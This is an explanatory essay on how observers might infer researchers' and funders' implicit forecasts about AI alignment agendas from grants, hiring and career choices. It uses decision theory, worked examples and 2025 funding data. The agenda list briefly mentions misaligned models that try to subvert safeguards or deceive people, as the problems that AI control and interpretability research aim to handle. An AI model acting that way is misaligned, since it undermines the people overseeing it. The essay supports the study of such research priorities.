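# Inferring implicit forecasts from alignment research and funding choices

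## What is an implicit forecast about an alignment agenda?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Researchers take very different approaches, and few researchers or funders have published a probability that a given approach will succeed. Observers who want to know what they expect often look instead at which work they funded, took up or hired for.

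In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $500,000 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. In its public write-up, the funder stated "strong reservations" about that research. It thought MIRI's main line of work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it would consider supporting.

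This $500,000 grant is consistent with several forecasts. Someone who saw only the payment might guess that the funder expected the research to succeed. After reading the explanation, they might instead guess that the funder expected it to fail, or saw a small chance of a very large benefit. The funder might also have paid mainly for things other than the research.

### Agendas and forecasts

An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of convention. Arb Research, which publishes the yearly Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, divided the work of the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. It grouped papers based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", according to the review's *Methodology*.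 Some of these agendas are tight programmes with a stated goal, but others are so large and leaderless that it is hard to say what would count as success, let alone how likely anyone thinks it is.

Five agendas serve as examples throughout. The descriptions follow Arb Research's survey, with some of its finer divisions merged.

- Interpretability: working out which internal computations and concepts produce a trained model's behaviour, so that people can predict what it will do in new situations or catch it deceiving them.
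- Agent foundations: building a mathematical and philosophical account of ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision-making, in the hope of eventually designing systems that stay safe even when they reflect on and alter themselves. This was MIRI's main line of work in 2016.
- Scalable oversight: finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides of a question, or by training a strong model on a weaker model's feedback.
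- AI control: assuming that a model is misaligned and trying to subvert its safeguards, and designing procedures that still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.
- Theory of how training shapes models: detecting and explaining the structural changes a network goes through as it learns, so that researchers can step in before dangerous capabilities or bad values have formed.

An implicit forecast is a probability that an observer attributes to someone because it would explain that person's choice. The person may never have formed it, and two observers who start from different assumptions can attribute quite different probabilities to the same choice. An explicit forecast, by contrast, is a stated probability that a described event will happen by a given date, such as "a 20% chance that by 2030 an interpretability tool can find a deliberately hidden goal in any commercial model"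 (the figures are invented).

Real statements often fall between the two. *The Plan* sets out a programme that starts with resolving basic confusions about agency and then moves to building an AI that correctly learns human values. It gives this programme a "Better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". That is unusually frank for the field, but it is a lower bound rather than an exact probability, and the deadline has no fixed date, since "in time" means before the arrival of AI capable of killing everyone. *The Plan* also gives a median of perhaps 10 to 15 years until advanced AI, which it calls a gut estimate.

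### Three things "it will work" can mean

A researcher who says that an agenda will probably work may mean that it will reach its technical goal, such as building an interpretability tool that recovers the computation inside a model. She may mean that developers will adopt the result, which also depends on its cost, its convenience and whether it still fits the systems that companies are building by then. Or she may mean that the result will lower the risk from advanced AI, which most funders in this area say is their goal.

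An alignment agenda can meet its technical goal and be widely adopted without reducing the risk from AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. It met its immediate technical goal, and AI companies widely adopted it, but alignment researchers still dispute whether it lowered the risk. Critics argue that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, which sped up progress towards dangerous ones, and that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause. Defenders reply that nobody can study the harder problems productively until the basic method is running, and that companies would have arrived at it anyway. If the critics are right, someone who forecast in 2017 that RLHF would "work" was right if they meant that it would meet its technical goal or be adopted, but wrong if they meant that it would reduce risk, which mattered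 most.

An agenda can be much more likely to reach its technical goal than to lower risk by doing so. A researcher might give an agenda a 50% chance of reaching its technical goal, a 40% chance of being adopted by developers if it does, and a 30% chance of noticeably lowering the risk if they adopt it. Her probability for the whole sequence is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so she could say "50%" to one colleague and "6%" to another without changing her mind. The 6% covers only the route through full technical success, and partial results can help as well. *The Plan*, for example, predicts that its unfinished work on abstraction will supply interpretability tools whether or not the rest of the programme succeeds.

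Open Philanthropy reports that some of its technical advisors thought solving MIRI's research problems could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult. The advisors generally did not think that solving them would be crucial for reducing risk. A single figure for "the agenda's chances" would have combined the judgement about how difficult progress would be with the judgement about how much solving the problems would reduce risk.

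The success probability, p, is the chance that an agenda reaches its stated goal, given all the effort one expects it to receive. The value if it works, V, is how much good the chooser thinks that success would do, for example how much risk it would remove. If the stated goal is technical, doubts about whether the result would be adopted or would reduce risk lower V rather than p. An observer who forgets this will mistake a low estimate of V for a low estimate of p, or the reverse.

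### Why anyone wants them

The simplest reason to infer forecasts about alignment agendas is that explicit ones are scarce. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a typical entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, covers work that applies lightweight interpretability tools directly to safety problems. The entry explains how the work would help, names some of the people involved, lists papers, and estimates that the work occupies 30 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTEs), but it doesn't estimate how likely the work is to succeed.

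A student choosing a field, or a donor deciding whose lead to follow, wants to know what experienced people expect, but finds mostly reasons for hope. The lack of numbers also makes past judgement very hard to check. If a funder backed six agendas in 2018 and one has since done well, its judgement may have been excellent, if it thought each had a one-in-six chance and said so internally, or poor, if it was confident in all six. An observer can't tell which from the grants alone. Someone who could recover the beliefs behind the grants could identify who had been well calibrated, meaning that their stated chances matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred, and could give those people's current choices more weight.

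A researcher who spends five years on an agenda gives up whatever else those years could have produced, so they must have had some strong reason for the choice. That arguably makes the choice better evidence than praise at a conference, which risks nothing. But an observer cannot infer from the choice alone that the reason was a high estimate of p.

### From an act to a probability

A researcher might join an AI control team when she could have joined an interpretability team. Inferring a forecast from such a choice takes three steps, from the choice to a ranking of the options, from the ranking to a belief about marginal effect, and from that belief to a probability of success. Each step needs an assumption that the choice itself does not supply.

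The observer concludes from her taking the job that she ranked control above interpretability. This conclusion assumes that both offers were open to her at the same time and that the choice was hers, but usually only the accepted offer is public. If the interpretability team had already turned her down, her move is not evidence of how she ranked the two agendas.

From the ranking, the observer infers something about the marginal effect, Δp, which is how much one more researcher or grant raises an agenda's success probability. If she wants to do the most good, she should prefer the agenda with the larger Δp × V, so the observer has to assume she was maximising this and know how she sees V. If she thinks success in control would remove half as much risk as success in interpretability, choosing control implies that she expects to raise its chances by more than twice as much as she would raise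 interpretability's. If she thinks the two are equally valuable, her choice implies only that she expects to raise control's chances by more. She may also not have been thinking about risk. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *Defining alignment research* points out that many interpretability researchers simply want to understand how neural networks work, and that the surrounding community's hypothesis that this will help alignment more than capabilities is not an inherent part of the research goal.

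Inferring p from Δp is perhaps the least reliable step. Someone who believes their own work will add a percentage point to an agenda's chance of success could equally expect that chance to go from 2% to 3% or from 60% to 61%. To tell which, an observer needs a view of how success depends on total effort, including how tractable and neglected the problem is and whether this particular person has a comparative advantage in it. The observer can't see any of these in the choice itself.

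Economists are familiar with this difficulty because they have typically inferred how people decide from what they choose. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) points out that many combinations of preferences and expectations may fit the same observed choices, so researchers commonly assume the expectations to get an answer. He concludes that choice data alone are inadequate and that it would be better to ask people for their probabilities. He was writing about economic behaviour in general, where researchers can often observe large numbers of similar decisions. Alignment funding offers at most a few hundred dissimilar ones, so his warning applies at least as strongly here.

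### Where the evidence comes from

Grant writeups are a funder's published accounts of why it made a grant. The funder's staff write them, often with some input from the recipient, which affects whose beliefs they contain. The investigators of the MIRI grant reviewed its page but did not write it, and MIRI's staff saw it before publication. The "we" on the page refers mainly to the opinions of three named Open Philanthropy employees, whose advisors did not all agree. An implicit forecast drawn from such a page is therefore a small group's forecast as summarised by someone else.

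Researchers write agenda documents, such as *The Plan*, usually to explain a programme and often to attract colleagues or money to it. These documents give the reasoning in far more detail than a grant does, but the researchers who write them have already chosen the agenda, and people who doubted it seldom write one.

Outsiders then interpret the documents. The Arb Research reviewers added their "best guess" at each agenda's implied optimism, labelling the case it targets as average, pessimistic or worst-case. The label describes roughly how hard a version of the alignment problem the researchers are preparing for. This is close to an implicit forecast, but of the problem's difficulty rather than the agenda's chances of success. The labels vary a good deal within a single field. In interpretability, the reviewers labelled the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms as worst-case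 work, and sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, as average-case. A single forecast for "interpretability researchers" would therefore average over people who seem to be preparing for different levels of difficulty.

The guesses can also be wrong. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, listed Alex Altair's agent foundations project as worst-case research, and someone from the project replied that it was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The reviewers had also estimated the project's size at 1 to 10 FTEs, and the reply gave it as 2. One correction doesn't show how often the guesses are wrong, but the 2025 edition says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry, so there are probably other wrong guesses.

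Hiring reflects both employers' decisions about which jobs to open and researchers' decisions about which to accept, but outside observers mostly see the resulting headcount. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and full-time-equivalent staff across the field, though a reader objected that it had probably left out dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work.

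Even an accurate headcount does not show whose beliefs it reflects. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is true, the distribution of staff inside a company is weak evidence of what its leadership expects to succeed. The same survey lists more than 500 FTEs ("in some sense") for what it calls iterative alignment, more than eight times the 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. Iterative alignment means adjusting models by optimising their outputs, which is the job of the post-training teams at most large AI companies. Post-training is also how a company turns a raw model into a product it can sell, so the difference in staffing should not be read as the industry's odds on the two approaches.

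## What does choosing one agenda over another imply about belief?

Suppose a funder has one grant to make and two agendas, A and B, that could use the money. She cares only about results, either grant would cost her the same, and she picks A. If she chose well by her own lights, she believed that

V(A) × Δp(A) ≥ V(B) × Δp(B)

Each side, the value of success times the rise in its chance, is the benefit she expects from one grant. Dividing through turns the condition into a ratio:

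Δp(A) / Δp(B) ≥ V(B) / V(A)

Her choice therefore limits the ratio of the two effects but not their size. If she thinks success in B would be worth three times as much as success in A, she could believe her work would raise A's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points and B's by 0.1, or by only 0.003 and 0.001 respectively.

The success probability p appears in neither line, so an observer can infer only the limits that follow from a probability being between 0 and 1. If her grant raises A's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, that chance must be at least 0.3% with the grant and at most 99.7% without it. She may even think B is much more likely to succeed. If B already has all the money it can use, she might put its chance at 70% with or without her grant, and still fund A because the money would raise A's chance from 2% to 2.3%.

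The inequality also assumes that she is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of removing ten points of danger is as good to her as the certain removal of a tenth of a point. A funder who wants to be sure of achieving something might reject the less certain agenda even when its expected benefit is larger, and an observer using the inequality would then underestimate how highly she rates it. The two values may also depend on each other. If AI control worked perfectly, less risk would be left for interpretability to remove, so her V for one agenda partly reflects what she expects of the other.

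### From a funding bar to a forecast

Observers rarely know which rival agenda a funder passed over to make a grant. They can instead compare the grant with the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant.

Suppose a funder will pay at most $100 million for each percentage point by which a project lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe (all figures here are invented). If the funder gives $1 million to a group working on agent foundations, they must expect the grant to lower that chance by at least 0.01 percentage points. If success in agent foundations would lower it by 10 points, the grant has to raise the chance of success by at least 0.01 / 10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. We can't infer how likely the funder thinks success is, because a rise from 0.9% to 1% and a rise from 79.9% to 80% would both justify the grant.

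Even the 0.1 depends on two numbers the observer had to supply. The table gives the smallest Δp that would justify the same $1 million grant under other assumptions.

| Most the funder will pay per point of risk removed | Success removes 1 point | Success removes 10 points | Success removes 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 percentage points | 1 | 0.2 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
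| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The largest entry is 5,000 times the smallest. Published statements might rule out some entries, but few funders state a threshold in these units, and the others may not have one. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to set such a threshold, classes randomised trials as "impossible". It rates direct estimates of risk reduction as feasible "with effort", and answers "maybe" on whether to use them. An observer who assumes a threshold of $100 million a point may be attributing to the funder a calculation that nobody there made.

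The bar also gives only a minimum for how highly the funder valued a grant. To an outsider, a grant that the funder considers twenty times better than the bar looks the same as one that barely cleared it. A rejected application would give a maximum, since the funder must have valued it below the bar, but funders seldom publish rejections.

### Savage's bets

Decision theorists were trying to separate probability from value long before anyone funded alignment research. The best-known attempt is the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) describes theories of this kind as deriving probabilities and utilities jointly from a person's preferences over acts. An act is anything whose outcome depends on how the world turns out, such as a bet.

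A researcher might be offered a choice between $100 if someone builds a certain interpretability tool by 2030 and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she bets on the tool, she presumably thinks its chance is above one half, because the prize is the same either way. Replacing the coin with a lottery at 60%, then 70%, would narrow down her probability. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over all possible acts meet certain consistency conditions, one can represent them with a utility for each outcome and a single set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to the person in every state of the world.

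Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines a case that the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his opinion of her chances is informative. A decision theorist tries to learn that opinion by letting him bet on the outcome.

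Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A $100 bet on success is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The decision theorist, assuming that he values $100 equally whether she lives or dies, would conclude that he considers success twice as likely as failure, a probability of 2/3. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would gain nothing by betting on failure, and the decision theorist would conclude that he considers failure impossible.

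The decision theorist could not detect the mistake from Mr Smith's bets, because his preferences meet all of Savage's conditions in both versions. In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the value of everything that happens in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, without changing any choice. Baccelli concludes that even a complete record of preferences supports only one firm statement about belief, which is that if a person cares what she receives in some event, she gives that event a probability above zero.

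Theorists have repaired Savage's method by adding another kind of information. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed using the preferences a person would have if the states had given hypothetical probabilities. Mr Smith could consider which bet he would prefer if he knew the odds were even, which would isolate how much less he would value money as a widower. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) later pointed out that this system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, but found that a related system does guarantee one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices. The decision theorist can't observe how Mr Smith would bet if he believed different odds, so in practice has to ask him.

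### Work that matters only if alignment is hard

Much alignment funding resembles Mr Smith's bets, because the value of the work depends on facts that nobody knows yet. A breakthrough in agent foundations could be decisive if alignment turns out to be hard, but would add little if it turns out to be easy, since ordinary engineering at AI companies may then be enough. A grant for agent foundations is therefore, in effect, a bet that wins only if alignment is hard.

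Two funders with opposite views about how hard alignment is could both make the same bet. In a hypothetical case, each chooses between agent foundations, which helps only if alignment is hard, and incremental improvements to current training methods, which help only if it is easy.

| | Chance that alignment is hard | Good done by agent foundations if it is hard | Good done by training improvements if it is easy | Expected good, agent foundations | Expected good, training improvements |
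|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic funder | 20% | 40 | 5 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Pessimistic funder | 80% | 10 | 20 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

Both funders choose agent foundations, and both would switch if the price of the training improvements fell by more than half, so their responses to prices would not distinguish them either. An observer who assumed equal stakes in the two worlds would infer that both funders assign a two-thirds probability to "alignment is hard", which is far too high for the optimist and too low for the pessimist. Their choice reveals probability multiplied by stake, and that product happens to be the same for both.

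A team whose agenda is labelled "worst-case" in Arb Research's survey may consider that case quite unlikely. It may have chosen the work because it thinks others will handle the milder cases, where its own contribution would hardly matter. Reading the label as a sign of pessimism repeats the decision theorist's mistake with Mr Smith.

Betting real money would remove the problem for some questions and make it worse for others. A researcher's $100 is worth about the same to her whether or not a particular interpretability tool exists in 2030, so her bet on the tool is reasonably informative about what she believes. But if she expects advanced AI to kill everyone, she would gain nothing by winning a bet that it will, so refusing that bet, even at generous odds, doesn't mean she thinks the catastrophe is unlikely.

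### Filling in the missing half

Choices reveal only a combination of beliefs and preferences, so an observer who wants to infer one has to assume the other. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities, and then infer preferences from choices. Manski argues that this assumption is often "implausible in the extreme", because a person trying to learn those probabilities faces the same problems of limited data as the economist who studies her.

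Manski illustrates the danger with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people value fairness. He imagines six types of proposer. Each type cares either about only its own payoff or about both players' payoffs, and holds one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With $100 to divide, the best offers for each type are as follows.

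| Belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from 1/2 at an offer of $0 to certainty at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Chance rises from 0 at $0 to certainty at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Chance rises from 0 at $0 to certainty at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer an even split, but two of those four are selfish and offer half because they fear that the other player would reject less. An experimenter who saw only the $50 offers could not tell which players were being generous and which were being cautious.

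People who infer forecasts from alignment grants make the same argument in reverse. They assume the preferences, typically that everyone involved wants to reduce the same risk and roughly agrees on how much each agenda would contribute, and then infer beliefs from the grants. A wrong assumption is just as misleading here. In Manski's work on schooling, a researcher who wrongly assumed that young people used their own ability to predict their earnings could conclude that they didn't care about earnings. Similarly, an observer who wrongly assumes that a funder sees interpretability as a complete solution could conclude that the funder doubts it will succeed, when the funder actually expects it to succeed but thinks success would remove only a small part of the risk.

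Assuming that funders know the true odds would not help either. There have been too few comparable agendas for anyone to have learned how often such work succeeds, and the observer is trying to infer those odds.

Manski prefers to ask people for their probabilities directly, and suggests letting them give a range when they have no precise figure in mind. That seems sensible for a question such as whether agent foundations will ever produce a usable theory.

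### What more choices would add

An observer can learn more from several choices than from one. Suppose a funder prefers A to B when both cost $1 million, but switches to B when A costs $3 million and B still costs $1 million. Then she thinks A's expected benefit is at least as large as B's and no more than three times as large. The first choice alone gives only the lower bound, and choices at further prices would narrow the range. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences this way, from many purchases by the same person at different prices and incomes. Manski calls the idea "beautifully simple" but regards it as a thought experiment, because researchers rarely have such data on any one person. He says the same of Savage's theory, which would require watching someone choose from a great many sets of options.

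Some comparisons also remove V, the value of success, from the problem. When a funder chooses between two interpretability teams with the same goal, success is worth the same whichever team achieves it, so the choice shows which team the funder expects to raise the chance of success more. This is probably the clearest inference that ordinary grants allow, but it doesn't show what the funder thinks of interpretability compared with control.

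The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the donor Jaan Tallinn, comes closest to running Samuelson's thought experiment in this field. In its 2025 round, twelve evaluators, called recommenders, each specified a marginal utility function for every application. This is a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, given how much the organisation had already received. Tallinn drew up similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender, and software combined the two sets of curves. The process recommended $34.33 million in total, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

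The Survival and Flourishing Fund then used the same curves to simulate what it would have recommended with more money, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The organisations include MIRI; Timaeus, which studies how training shapes models; FAR AI, a nonprofit with a broad programme of safety research; and METR, which measures what AI models can do.

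| Organisation | Recommended in the round | Further amount if the budget grew by $5 million | Further amount if it grew by $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

Under the actual budget, MIRI received almost three times as much as METR. With another $15 million, their totals would have been nearly equal, at about $1.77 million and $1.76 million. Anyone who treated grant size as a measure of confidence would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two budgets, even though the recommenders' opinions were the same in both. The simulation suggests that the recommenders saw a good deal of further work at METR that narrowly missed being funded, and much less at MIRI.

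Even so, the simulated figures are weaker evidence than real choices at several budgets would be. Tallinn's curves covered only the first $5 million of extra money. The fund divided the remaining $10 million among recommenders in proportion to his existing curves, so some of the change between the last two columns may reflect how much weight each recommender's judgement received.

The recommenders also disagreed. Those in the round's Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, and those in its Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000, about 34 times as much. The gap might reflect different beliefs or different values. It might also have arisen because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI and so had a conflict of interest. A forecast attributed to "the fund" would combine all of this into one number.

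The round even had something like varied prices, because many applicants agreed to take part of their money as a matching pledge. Tallinn pays such a pledge only when other donors contribute, at rates such as half, one or three times the outside donation. A pledge that draws in outside money gets the organisation more funding for each of his dollars, and the software raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted one. The final amounts therefore reflect both the recommenders' opinion of an organisation and the terms it accepted. For example, $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 was a matching pledge.

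Seeing all the recommenders' curves would give an observer far more information than any list of grants does. A curve gives the value of each additional dollar, which for a recommender who cares only about an agenda's success is V multiplied by the rise in p that the dollar buys. Adding up the whole curve therefore gives V × (p with the money − p without it). Dividing by V would give a minimum for p, but the recommenders didn't have to state V, so the curves don't separate how likely success is from how much it matters. The curves are also for organisations rather than agendas. Nearly all the grants are for general support, so a recommender who rated FAR AI highly may have had any of its projects in mind, or its staff.

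The Survival and Flourishing Fund is running another round with Tallinn in 2026. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million and plans to announce its recommendations in the autumn. Comparing the two years could be informative if the same people judge the same organisations, but it would require assuming that neither their beliefs nor the organisations' plans had changed much in between, which is a strong assumption for AI in 2026. Alignment funding thus provides repeated choices and some variation in budgets and prices, but an observer almost never knows the stakes, and would need to know them to separate what a funder expects from what she thinks success is worth.

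## How do tractability, neglectedness and comparative advantage blur the inference?

Even an observer who knew exactly how much a researcher valued success in every agenda would still have to infer the success probability, p, from the marginal effect, Δp. Tractability, crowding and the researcher's own skills all affect that inference.

### Splitting the marginal effect

A simple model keeps these factors apart. Let q be the chance that an agenda's approach is sound, meaning that it would succeed if enough people worked on it. Let R be the number of researchers already on it, and k its tractability, which sets how quickly effort pays off. Then

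p = q(1 − e^(−kR))

If nobody works on an approach, p is zero. As R grows, p rises towards q but never exceeds it, because more effort cannot make an unsound approach work. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used the same curve to study how scientists should divide themselves among rival methods, and called q a method's "intrinsic prospects".

If the chooser would be m times as productive on the agenda as an ordinary researcher, she raises its chance of success by about

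Δp = m × q × k × e^(−kR)

The last factor, e^(−kR), is the share of the achievable chance that existing researchers have left for newcomers. If k is 0.01, that share is 82% with 20 existing researchers and 14% with 200.

Since q × e^(−kR) equals q − p, the formula can also be written as Δp = m × k × (q − p). Each ordinary newcomer closes a fraction k of the gap between the agenda's present chance of success and the highest chance it could reach. If a researcher considers two agendas equally sound and equally tractable, and would be equally good at both, she therefore adds more by joining the one with the lower p. An observer who assumed she had chosen the agenda she thought more likely to succeed would infer the opposite of what she believes.

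### Joining the less likely agenda

Suppose a researcher values success in agendas A and B equally, would have average productivity in either (m = 1), and thinks k is 0.01 for both.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the approach is sound, q | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Researchers already on it, R | 200 | 20 |
| Success probability, p | about 35% | about 1.8% |
| Effect of one more researcher, Δp | 0.00054 | 0.00082 |

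She thinks A is 19 times likelier to succeed, and she still joins B, because she would add half as much again there.

If she were twice as productive on A as on B, her effect on A would double to 0.00108 and she would join A, even though her beliefs about both agendas had not changed. An advantage of slightly more than 1.5 to 1 would be enough to change her choice, and differences of that size are probably common. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, claims that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. That claim is rough, and a person's choice depends only on the ratio between her own productivities on the two agendas. Someone ten times as productive as her colleagues on both would therefore choose as an average researcher does. A specialist's choice, however,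 may mostly reflect her training.

Her choice depends on how many researchers she believes each agenda has, and she may be wrong. If she believed that A had 158 researchers or fewer, she would join A, and estimates of agenda sizes such as Arb Research's are loose enough to allow an error that large. She would also join A if she expected B to grow beyond about 61 people while A stayed at 200, because others would soon have done the easier work on B. Her decision would then depend on a forecast about other people's careers, which an observer could easily mistake for a forecast about the research.

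### What tractability does

Tractability can also change her choice. The next table shows the effect of one more researcher, in percentage points, when k varies for both agendas together and q, R and m keep their earlier values.

| Tractability, k | p for A | p for B | Added to A | Added to B | She joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25% | 1.0% | 0.074 | 0.045 | A |
| 0.01 | 35% | 1.8% | 0.054 | 0.082 | B |
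| 0.02 | 39% | 3.3% | 0.015 | 0.134 | B |

Her choice changes when k passes about 0.0077, a threshold nobody could locate in a real field. Halving k for B alone would also make her choose A.

When k is higher, A is more tractable and more likely to succeed, but an additional researcher improves its chances less because the first 200 have already solved more of the problem. So an observer can't assume that someone who turned A down thought it intractable, since she may have thought it so tractable that she would add little.

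Tractability is also hard to distinguish from soundness while an agenda is young. When few people work on it, e^(−kR) is close to 1, and both p and Δp depend almost entirely on the product q × k. Suppose one of B's 20 researchers gives it a 10% chance of being sound, with k at 0.01, and another gives it a 50% chance, with k at 0.002. The first would estimate B's current chance of success at 1.8% and the second at 2.0%. They would expect a new colleague to raise that chance by 0.082 and 0.096 percentage points, respectively. The two would probably make the same choices about B for years, even though their estimates of its chance of being sound differ by a factor of five.

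All of this assumes that the first researchers achieve the most. Kitcher also considered fields in which progress is slow until a critical mass has gathered, then fast, then slow again. Under his curve for that case, if both agendas needed 250 people to reach their full chance of success, one more researcher would add 0.15 percentage points to A and only 0.02 to B. She would therefore join A, and B's small size would count against it. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish for whole problems, but that they might increase at very small scales and are more likely to do so inside organisations. Many alignment agendas have fewer than 20 people, so the exception for very small scales may well apply to them.

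### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders and researchers in this field choose work with these factors explicitly in mind. Open Philanthropy created the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework in the early 2010s to compare causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. 80,000 Hours later developed a quantitative version that multiplies three quantities:

- how much good it would do to solve the whole problem,
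- what fraction of the problem people would solve by doubling the effort on it,
- how large an addition one more person or dollar is, relative to the effort already going in.

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one more person or dollar would do. An agenda's probability of success is not one of these factors. Tractability measures how much that probability would rise with more resources, and a probability that is already high may have little room to rise.

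Doubling the effort on A would add 4.7 percentage points to its chance of success and take 200 more people, while doubling it on B would add 1.5 points and take 20. A therefore scores higher on tractability as the framework defines it, and B scores higher on neglectedness. Overall, B ranks higher because it gains 0.074 points per added person, compared with 0.023 for A. Even if a funder published all of these scores, readers would still have to guess p.

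The weaknesses that critics find in the framework also affect any inference from it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that extra funding achieves more in a neglected cause. The formula for Δp supports this. If the researcher gave B a 5% chance of being sound instead of 10%, her effect there would fall to 0.00041 and she would join A, even though B would still have only a tenth as many people.

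80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have stayed away for bad reasons. They may instead have examined an agenda and judged it unsound. Someone who joins it anyway might disagree with them about q, or might agree that it will probably fail but see more room to contribute.

The number of people counted as working on an agenda also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. 80,000 Hours concedes that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for paying more attention to neglected solutions, though it admits that there are more solutions than problems and that they are harder to list. Alignment agendas are all proposed solutions to one problem. If 20 people work on a particular interpretability technique and 200 work on interpretability as a whole, the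 newcomer's estimated effect is six times larger when R is 20 than when it is 200 (with k at 0.01). An observer who used one of these boundaries when she had used the other would misread her estimate of q by the same factor.

The same reasoning applies to individual grants. The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, considers how an applicant would use additional money as well as how cost-effective their existing work is. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but could not use millions productively. The fund may therefore refuse a project it admires because it thinks the project already has enough money.

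### Comparative advantage

So far we have assumed that the researcher chooses alone. When several people have to fill a limited number of posts, the best post for each of them depends on what the others can do.

Suppose one post is open in interpretability and one in theory, and a unit of output is worth the same in either. Ana would produce 10 units in interpretability or 8 in theory. Ben would produce 6 in interpretability or 1 in theory. If Ana takes the interpretability post, where she is most productive, and Ben takes the theory post, they produce 10 + 1 = 11 units. If they swap, they produce 8 + 6 = 14. Ana should take the theory post, because the swap lowers her output by 2 units and raises Ben's by 5.

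In this example, Ana takes the theory job although she doesn't think theory is the more promising agenda and isn't better at it. An observer who saw only her choice might wrongly infer either. With unlimited posts, both she and Ben should do interpretability, for a total of 16. If Ben were going to take the theory post whatever she did, she should take interpretability. To interpret her choice, an observer would have to know how many posts there were, what Ben could do and whether he was likely to adjust his plans to hers.

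80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a real example. In the organisation's early days, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt each considered either running it or taking a well-paid job and donating to it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so the best arrangement was for Todd to become chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning money if his options were considered without Matt's. An outsider could have read Matt's decision to earn money elsewhere as a lack of confidence in the organisation.

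The article advises people to give comparative advantage some weight when each extra worker in a role adds less than the last, or when roles depend on one another, provided that other people respond to their choices. It says comparative advantage matters more in small groups than in large populations. It also warns that comparative advantage is harder to judge than personal fit, because it depends on everyone else's skills as well as one's own. Many researchers who try to follow their comparative advantage probably misjudge it, which makes their choices even harder to interpret.

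An employer's other candidates matter for a similar reason. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager how much the next-best candidate would achieve. If someone else would fill the post anyway, the new hire adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. Suppose the researcher choosing between A and B learns that the runner-up for A's post is 90% as productive as she is, while B's post would stay empty. Her m on A falls from 1 to 0.1, and B becomes about 15 times as good a choice as A. The gap narrows if the runner-up would do other useful work after losing the post to her. Popular agendas attract strong applicants, so a talented researcher may avoid one because other talented people think well of it.

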